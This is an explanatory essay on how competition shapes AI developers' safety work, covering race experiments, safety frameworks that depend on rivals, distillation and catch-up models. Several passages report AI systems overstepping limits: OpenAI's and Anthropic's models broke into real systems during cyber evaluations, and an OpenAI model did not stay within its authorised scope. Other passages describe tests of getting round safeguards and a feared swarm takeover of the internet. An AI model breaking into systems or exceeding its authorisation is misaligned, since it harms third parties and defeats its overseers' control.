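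The player who got further won 100 points, and tied players shared them. Unsafe moves also paid more in each round: 2.4 points if the rival moved safely and 2 if it did not, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was:

risk of setback = maximum risk × share of the player's moves that were unsafe

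The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. We can calculate from these rules what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race:

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe, the rest safe | All safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All unsafe | All safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
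| All unsafe | All unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| All safe | All unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Always playing unsafe is a bad strategy at the higher risk levels, but a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that never makes one. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move raises a player's average earnings from 59 to 99.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected players to move safely more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how often those players made unsafe moves.

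The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 60% and 90% groups made unsafe moves about equally often, and their attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices. The researchers then added the 10% group, which made unsafe moves more often than the other two. Players therefore seem to have paid some attention to the danger, but did not distinguish between a high risk and a very high one.

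The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after their predictions had failed. They examined 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward, to see what came before an unsafe move. The table shows how the odds of an unsafe move changed in four versions of the analysis. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

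| Analysis | After an unsafe move by the rival | For each step the player is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | × 2.4 (p < 0.001) | × 1.1 (p < 0.1) |
| With interactions | × 1.9 (p = 0.001) | × 0.8 (p = 0.11) |
| With interactions and the player's first move | × 1.8 (p = 0.002) | × 0.7 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model | × 1.3 (p = 0.057) | × 0.8 (p = 0.064) |

In the last three rows, the figures for the rival's move apply when the player's own last move was safe, and the figures for position apply when both players' last moves were safe.

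The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of whether a player would make an unsafe move. In the simple regression, a player with a 50% chance of making an unsafe move after the rival played safely would have about a 70% chance after the rival played unsafely. The association was much weaker in the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline. Part of the association in the other models may therefore exist only because some pairs played unsafely throughout.

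The evidence on race position is weaker still. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe moves in three versions of the analysis, but only one result is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the simple regression shows a slight association in the opposite direction. The direction also depends on the previous moves. In the third version, if the player's last move was unsafe and the rival's was safe, each step ahead was associated with about a fifth higher odds of another unsafe move. The paper's title therefore overstates the statistical evidence, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

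The researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which players gradually adopt strategies that earn more. With a maximum risk of 10%, the most successful strategy was to move unsafely every time. At 60% it was to begin unsafely and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it was to begin safely and then copy. The model reproduced the general pattern in the data, but it fitted best when the researchers allowed for a lot of random behaviour. They had also chosen its strategies after seeing how people played.

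### From volunteers to companies

The experiment gives some evidence that recklessness can spread. People responded to a rival's risk-taking, while their own taste for risk predicted little about their behavior. Company leaders may well respond the same way when a rival releases a model early.

But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas other people would bear much of the harm from an AI company's risks, so a company might take greater risks than these players did. It might also take smaller ones, because it answers to regulators and its employees may resign. Players could see exactly how many risks their rival had taken, but AI companies usually cannot.

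The rules also meant that a player who had fallen behind could catch up only by moving unsafely, because the rival always advanced at least as far as a safe move would. A real developer that is behind can make a discovery or copy the leader. If copying is cheap, a follower may feel less need to cut its safety work, though nobody has tested this in an experiment.

### Promises that depend on rivals

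Several leading developers have written policies that resemble the strategy of starting safely and then copying the rival. The developers promise certain safeguards but allow themselves to do less if others do less.

Anthropic once appeared to promise safety whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under this commitment, the company would pause if it could not put the required measures in place in time.

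Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The change was less abrupt than it looked. Someone who had pushed for it points out in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. They also accept that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

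Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, such as those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

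Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the case that worries people who defend racing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026), but that freedom is much weaker than a promise. The top three developers were so close in late 2026 that Anthropic could hardly have shown that it had a significant lead.

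Anthropic's own rules make it harder for the company to justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other companies create anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, though it may leave out sensitive details.

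Anthropic's exception depends partly on who is ahead, whereas OpenAI's applies if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". In that case, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the rival's.

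In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some protections for the whole industry and said that its own decision to adopt them might depend on whether other developers did too.

| Developer | What could loosen its safeguards | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Losing a significant lead while a competitor lacks strong safety measures | Board and trust approval if the company relies heavily on the danger from others |
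| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The four conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | No specific conditions in that passage |

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival can still allow large cuts to its safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, with two careful companies at 8 and a careless one at 2. Each careful company could drop to 3 and still meet the requirement. The main barrier is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

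None of these clauses shows that a company that falls behind will do less on safety. Anthropic was at or near the frontier when it loosened its commitments. It did so because it expected rivals to be careless, though it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

OpenAI also announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities, and during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level. By December OpenAI was asking for shared standards, so that developers that take more precautions would not be at a disadvantage. It complained that it had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's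 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company that cannot see its rivals' precautions cannot match them, and may assume that they are weak.

### Whether trailing developers do less

Independent ratings suggest that followers do less on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and helped fund the race experiment, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 its reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got a D or lower.

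These grades rank the companies in the same order as their positions at the frontier, but they depend partly on whether companies publish their policies and test results. A company that tests its models carefully and keeps the results private would get a low grade. The grades also predate the most serious incidents of 2026.

Published evaluations show a similar gap. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Moonshot published no cyber results for Kimi K3, but that model was much weaker at cyberattacks, so Moonshot had less danger to report.

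A company six months behind the leader may need only the safeguards that the leader needed six months ago, so it is fairer to compare what developers did when their models reached the same level than what they do on the same date. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. These protections include classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. By April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any model had in May 2025. Moonshot released the model's weights, so anyone could run it without such classifiers.

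That comparison supports the view that some followers do less on safety at the same level of capability. It is far from conclusive, because a model can have a high overall score and still know less about biology. The difference may also come from Moonshot's decision to publish its weights. Being behind makes that decision more attractive, since a free model can win users who would otherwise choose a stronger one. But Meta also published weights when it was much closer to the front.

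A better test would follow one company as its position changed. In March 2025, Google took first place on Epoch's index with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but published the model card about three weeks after the model. xAI caught up with the frontier in July 2025 with Grok 4 and did not publish a model card until August. Both companies were coming from behind, which fits the idea that catching up leads to haste. But OpenAI was leading when it released its deep research tool in February 2025, and it also took about three weeks to publish the safety report. These three cases show that documentation suffers when companies hurry, but there is little sign that only followers hurry.

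### Careful followers and careless leaders

Meta's delay of a Muse model suggests that followers do not always put speed first. The company was well behind the frontier in September 2026, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had delayed the model because of safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model was also late for other reasons.

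The leaders also had serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and for the test OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI established that its own models were responsible. Axios reports that Anthropic then found its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations.

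*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. More than a year earlier, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

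Counting incidents would be a misleading way to compare leaders with followers, and would make the leaders look worse. A model has to be very capable to break into a well-protected company, so leaders encounter this kind of accident first. They also monitor and publish more than most followers do, and a company that does neither may have had incidents that nobody knows about. The events of 2026 are good evidence that being ahead does not make a company safe, but we can't conclude much from them about whether leaders or followers are more careful.

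### Size, law and culture

Companies that trail may do less safety work for reasons unrelated to the race, the most obvious being their size. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies spend too little on safety research partly because much of the cost is fixed and comes up front. If a good testing programme costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.5% of a $10 billion annual budget but 10% of a $500 million one. Trout has an interest in the subject as an employee of a company that underwrites AI risks, but the point about fixed costs does not depend on the case for insurance.

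Other safety measures take more compute the more AI a company runs. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to all of a developer's work, the developer would get 83% as much done with the same chips. By the earlier rough rule that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, this would set the developer back by 3.25 × log₂(1.2), or a little less than a month. A follower would lose about as much time as a leader, so monitoring on this scale need not decide who wins.

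Size may explain some of the difference between OpenAI and Zhipu AI, but it cannot explain why Meta and xAI got such low grades. Both have far more money and compute than DeepSeek, which scored in the same range.

Companies may also publish because of the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company manages catastrophic risks to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Chinese developers that do little business in those places have less reason to write one. But the law cannot explain the whole pattern either. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before these rules existed, and Meta and xAI operate under the same American laws as the leaders.

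The remaining explanation is culture and strategy. People who were worried about dangerous AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies hired safety researchers long before they had much revenue. Meta and xAI started with different priorities. Culture and strategy probably explain more of the difference in safety between American companies than their positions in the race do, because those positions have changed several times while the companies' reputations for safety have changed much less. Falling behind may still have an effect, but nobody can isolate it reliably with so few companies and with wealth, location, culture and rank all overlapping.

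### Whether a copy keeps the safeguards

Imitation can make a follower's model less safe even if the follower never decides to cut safety work. A leader trains its model to refuse some requests, uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs, watches for suspicious accounts, and protects the weights from theft. A developer that distils the leader's model collects only its answers, so it doesn't get the classifiers, the monitoring or the security.

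The student model could still learn to refuse dangerous requests, but this is unlikely. The teacher model would rarely refuse questions about mathematics or programming, and the developer would filter out any refusals along with the other bad answers, leaving the student no examples of refusal to learn from.

Distillation can also weaken safeguards that the student already had. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on harmless examples can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues, found that the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models DeepSeek had started from. This is the best evidence that copying a skill can damage a safeguard, because it compares each student with the same model before distillation. However, R1 itself had weaker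 safeguards than the leading American models, so students of a safer teacher might do better.

Tests of models from companies accused of copying American ones are harder to interpret. In September 2025, when the US government's CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This does not show that distillation caused the gap, because DeepSeek may have invested less in safety training.

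An earlier test by the technology company Cisco supports this doubt. In January 2025, R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. But Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model failed to block 96% of them and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%, though nobody had accused either company of building these models by copying a rival. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block only 26%. DeepSeek's researchers later rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and similar to GPT-4o's, and said that an additional filtering system made it much safer. People who download the weights do not have to use that filter.

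Anthropic claims that Chinese developers have released models close to the frontier without guardrails against misuse, and Hindustan Times reports that the company gives this as a reason for blocking distillation. The tests of DeepSeek make the claim plausible for some models, but they are more than a year old. Anthropic would also lose business to cheap copies, so its claim should be checked with independent tests of newer models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

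### What copying does to the value of safety work

Cheap copying reduces the good that a leader can do by protecting its own model against misuse. Suppose the leader's safeguards stop a share b of the people who try to misuse it, and a share c of all would-be misusers could switch to an unprotected copy. Then:

share of misuse prevented = b × (1 − c)

Safeguards that would stop 90% of attempts at misuse prevent only 45% of misuse if half of the misusers can switch to a copy without safeguards, and only 9% if nine-tenths can. The leading developer might then reasonably ask whether safeguards that annoy its honest customers are still worthwhile.

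The calculation changes if the copy takes time to appear. If an unprotected copy that nine-tenths of misusers could use arrives after six months, the safeguards prevent about 50% of misuse over the first year. Software companies can also use those six months to fix flaws that the new model can exploit. A longer lag therefore makes a leader's safeguards more valuable, so defences against distillation can count as investment in safety as well as protection for the leader's business. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation, so failed attempts cost money.

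Copying reduces the value of preventing a leader's own accidents much less. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face in July 2026 whether or not a Chinese company had a similar model. A leader that expects rivals to copy it quickly therefore has reason to spend relatively more on controlling its systems during development and on securing its weights, and to rely less on filters that a copy will lack.

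Rivals can also copy safety methods, which can weaken the incentive to develop them. Trout notes that the benefits of safety research spill over to competitors. Suppose a project costs a leader 10 and is worth 6 to it and 6 to each of two rivals. The project is worth 18 in total, but the leader would lose 4 by paying for it alone. Each rival has the same reason to wait for someone else to produce it.

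Some companies may still have good reason to give such work away. Trout argues that a major AI accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, and compares it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. If the lower risk of an accident from safer rivals were worth another 5 to the leader, its loss of 4 would become a gain of 1.

Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that finds a much better safeguard, if Anthropic can do so at a similar or lower cost. This applies whether Anthropic is ahead or behind. A competitor that wants Anthropic to be safer can use this promise by publishing a safeguard that is cheap to copy.

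## Whether a leader can slow down without being overtaken

A leader can also make AI safer by advancing more slowly, which gives everyone more time to prepare for the next model. But this works only if no rival uses the time to overtake the leader.

Donald Trump thinks a rival would overtake a leader that slowed down. He opposes slowing AI development because he believes the United States must not lose its lead over China, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. People who hold this view expect followers to keep up their pace whatever the leader does, and so to catch up and then move ahead.

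Others expect Chinese companies to slow down if American companies do, because there would be less to copy. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it, because the boat is pulling the skier.

### The case that followers depend on the leader

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) proposes ways for the US government to slow American developers. It argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks that China's reliance on American chips and models is a reason to doubt the claim that the United States cannot slow down.

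Followers may depend on leaders for goals as well as methods. A source told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The company was then looking for something important to do, and its other ideas included nuclear fusion and air taxis. This is one person's guess, but it fits the pattern of Chinese versions following each American release. AI Under Heaven concludes that an American slowdown "may be no bad thing" as long as Chinese companies feel they have to copy.

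If the leader slowed down, DeepSeek and Moonshot would slow down too, but they would not stop, because they do research of their own. The comparison with a water-skier, who has no engine, therefore exaggerates their dependence on the leader. Their slowdown would also be delayed, because a follower six months behind still has six months of the leader's progress to absorb and can keep training on answers it has already collected.

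The dependence may also be temporary. AI Under Heaven warns that if a Chinese company distilled a model capable of improving itself, China would never need to copy the United States again. And the argument applies much better to countries than to companies. OpenAI and Google have strong research programmes, so they wouldn't slow down just because Anthropic stopped giving them things to copy.

### What happens after the follower draws level

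An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how a follower catches up. Suppose the follower is 7.5 points behind the leader on some index and gains 15 points a year. If the leader halts, the follower draws level in six months. The follower might make all its progress through original research, or it might gain 5 points a year from its own research and 10 from imitation, which ends when it has nothing left to copy.

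| Time since the leader halted | Follower that relies on original research | Follower that relies mostly on imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 points behind | 7.5 points behind |
| 6 months | Level | Level |
| 18 months | 15 points ahead | 5 points ahead |

Suppose the leader then restarts at 15 points a year. It passes the imitator within another six months, because the imitator is gaining only 5 points a year. It stays 15 points behind the original researcher unless it can go faster than before. A leader therefore risks losing its position temporarily to an imitator, but could lose it permanently to a capable original researcher.

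However, the example is too pessimistic about the first six months. In it, the imitator keeps its full speed until it catches up, but copying probably gets harder as the imitator has less left to learn.

### Gan's model of catching up

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, from November 2026, takes this into account. The follower advances by its own research and by diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which covers both replication and distillation. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the follower approaches:

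follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. If the follower's own research advances at a constant speed and the leader halts, then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. The imitator in the example gets 10 points a year from diffusion and 5 from research, so u is 2. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so the imitator needs almost 10 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind when the leader halted.

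Gan's full model covers the period in which AI takes over AI research, so both developers speed up as their models improve and their compute grows. The follower starts six months behind. The table shows how long the follower takes to catch up, depending on where its progress comes from. The middle column gives the speed of the follower's own research compared with the leader's at the same date and level of capability.

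| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research (leader = 1) | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The follower most dependent on the leader therefore takes nearly three times as long to overtake a halted leader as the most independent follower does, even though both start six months behind.

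The first row is Gan's main case, and it rests on judgments about China, not measurements. The AI Futures Project estimated the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, and Gan inferred the 81% diffusion share from them. Small differences in those estimates change the share a lot. In the simpler version of the model, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured the true share. If it were about half, the table suggests a halted leader would have roughly eight months.

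### How far a leader can slow down

A leader that slows down can keep its position for much longer than one that halts. Gan shows that a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the earlier example, the leader could slow from 15 points a year to 5 and stay ahead of the imitator. But it could not stay below 15 for long without being overtaken by the follower that gains 15 a year by original research.

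In Gan's main case, the leader could cut research from 50% of its compute to about 0.9% without losing first place. It could cut this far because the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. But the leader's lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving it no time to respond if the follower turned out to be faster than expected.

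Slowing down can also make the world less safe if the leader does it at the wrong time. Gan estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both developers race. If the leader pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the chance falls to 29%. But a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high raises the chance to 97%. Such a rule slows the leader most late in the period, when models are most capable, and gives a less careful follower time to reach the same dangerous level.

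The AI Futures Project disagrees about timing and would prefer to slow developers late, when the risk is highest and very capable AI can help with safety research. It concedes that slowing down earlier might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models, so the disagreement depends partly on how well the leader can protect its work.

Gan's low estimate of the risk with a pause assumes, generously, that the first developer to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI defensively. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower has finished too, the 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%, because a careless follower can still build the same thing later.

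A joint pause avoids this problem, but Gan finds that it gets harder to sustain over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarted would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. With Gan's invented payoffs, the two countries can keep cooperating for about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than they gain. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

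### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September by the head of a leading company, also argued for pacing. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

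Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

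The Anthropic co-founder argued that coordinated pacing could provide more time without the United States losing its lead. But he accepted that the size of this lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down, and he insisted that China must not overtake them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he therefore also wanted tighter controls on chips and stronger measures against model theft and distillation.

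The other companies' responses were mostly supportive. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis also supported the idea, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed it but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model and implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

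None of these replies committed a company to limiting its pace of development, which is much harder to agree to than admitting evaluators. In June, Anthropic had floated the idea of a global mechanism for a joint pause, on the condition that all the leading laboratories take part and prove that they are complying, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

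Governments were less receptive. Trump refused, and Alberto quotes the Chinese state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry set its own pace. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason for outsiders to check how any slowdown works.

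### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work by then. After the attack on Hugging Face, it imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a wider pause in training its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

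OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even so, OpenAI stayed in the leading group with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has also held back several times. In August it halted outside tests of its models' cyber skills and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its longest delay was earlier, between February and June. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release during those months and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

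The Mythos delay is the most informative of these cases because it lasted four months. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored less than a point above OpenAI's best public model on Epoch's index. OpenAI had evidently closed most of the gap even though it could not distil Mythos, which was not available to the public. This suggests that leading American companies can catch up with each other through their own research. But Anthropic delayed only the release, and its staff could use the model in the meantime, so the case does not show what would happen if a leader stopped its research.

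Anthropic's latest step does affect research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) repeats that a full pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for developers to slow down enough to build AI safely. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, but smaller research projects continue.

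Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project had suggested a far longer wait, perhaps nine months. These rules would give people time to study a new model before developers used it to help build the next one, and developers could continue their research with older models in the meantime.

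### Why the pauses prove little

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI and never made up the lost time, the delay would halve its lead. A six-month lead over a Chinese company would fall to four and a half months.

The effect is not visible yet. Anthropic had already trained the models it released in the autumn, and a model that starts pre-training in January could hardly appear before the spring. Outsiders cannot confirm the original date. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because Anthropic told investors about the delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But only Anthropic can decide when its safety work is good enough for training to start.

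The pauses of 2026 are even weaker evidence on whether followers depend on leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed different parts of their work at different times, and the frontier kept moving, so Chinese developers always had new American models to copy. A proper test would require all the leading companies to hold back stronger models for at least half a year. A sharp slowdown in Chinese progress would then make the comparison with a water-skier much more plausible, while progress at the same speed would make Trump's fear look more reasonable.

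Some people doubt that fear of being overtaken should decide whether a leader slows down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further after catching up. He is right to treat catching up and pulling ahead as separate questions, because a country can be six months from catching up and still years from a large lead.

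### Making imitation harder

A leader that wants room to slow down can try to stop followers from copying it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Anthropic's own defences have reportedly stopped most harvesting of its models' outputs, but they may cost the company 5–7% of its revenue, which is worthwhile only if it values its lead highly.

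Anthropic has also asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal and to treat it as seriously as breaches of chip export controls, according to AI Under Heaven. American officials have threatened sanctions against Chinese companies over distillation, and China has promised countermeasures. The Chinese Communist Party seems unlikely to discourage the practice. In August its main theoretical magazine, Qiushi, defended distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI development open.

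Less imitation would lengthen the lead, but perhaps not by much at first. Gan finds that halving diffusion raises the catch-up time in the main case from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might do, raises it to 13.5. Defences against distillation may cut diffusion by less than half, even if they stop nearly all distillation, because followers can still read papers, hire staff and learn from what products can do.

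Measures against imitation help most if a leader adopts them well before it wants to slow down, because the lead takes time to grow. In the earlier example, the follower stays 7.5 points behind because imitation makes up for its slower research. If diffusion were half as fast and the leader kept moving, the gap would gradually widen to 15 points, doubling the catch-up time from about 10 months to 20.

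They could also push followers towards original research, which ByteDance has already chosen. Hindustan Times suggests that the United States may be better off with Chinese companies that distil than with companies that learn to reach the frontier alone. The table continues the example to show this trade-off, assuming that the leader gains 15 points a year until it halts and that an effective ban ends all imitation.

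| | Follower keeps imitating | Imitation ends, own research stays at 5 a year | Imitation ends, own research rises to 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time if the leader halts now | 10 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Catch-up time if the leader halts in a year | 10 months | 42 months | 15 months |
| Slowest pace at which the leader stays ahead | 5 a year | 5 a year | 10 a year |

If the follower cannot improve its own research, ending imitation gives the leader far more time. If the follower can double its own research, the leader still gains time by waiting a year before it halts, but it can no longer slow down as much without losing its lead. The follower would also keep advancing after catching up.

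The better outcome for the leader seems more likely in the next year or two. Followers had strong reasons to improve their research before anyone blocked distillation, and ByteDance's refusal to copy has so far left it further behind. The risk grows over time, because Chinese companies have plenty of talented researchers and would have more reason to let them try their own ideas. A government that blocks imitation to gain time should use that time soon, because the policy may slowly create the kind of independent rival the government fears.

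### Sharing knowledge so that followers stop racing

The opposite approach is to give followers some of the leader's knowledge in return for a promise not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, takes the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power in return. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so, although alliances and other pressures also help explain this.

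In one model, two states can each invest in AI research. A discovery brings immediate benefits and may also be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the proposed deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower an older discovery, so the follower keeps improving but stays the same distance behind. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

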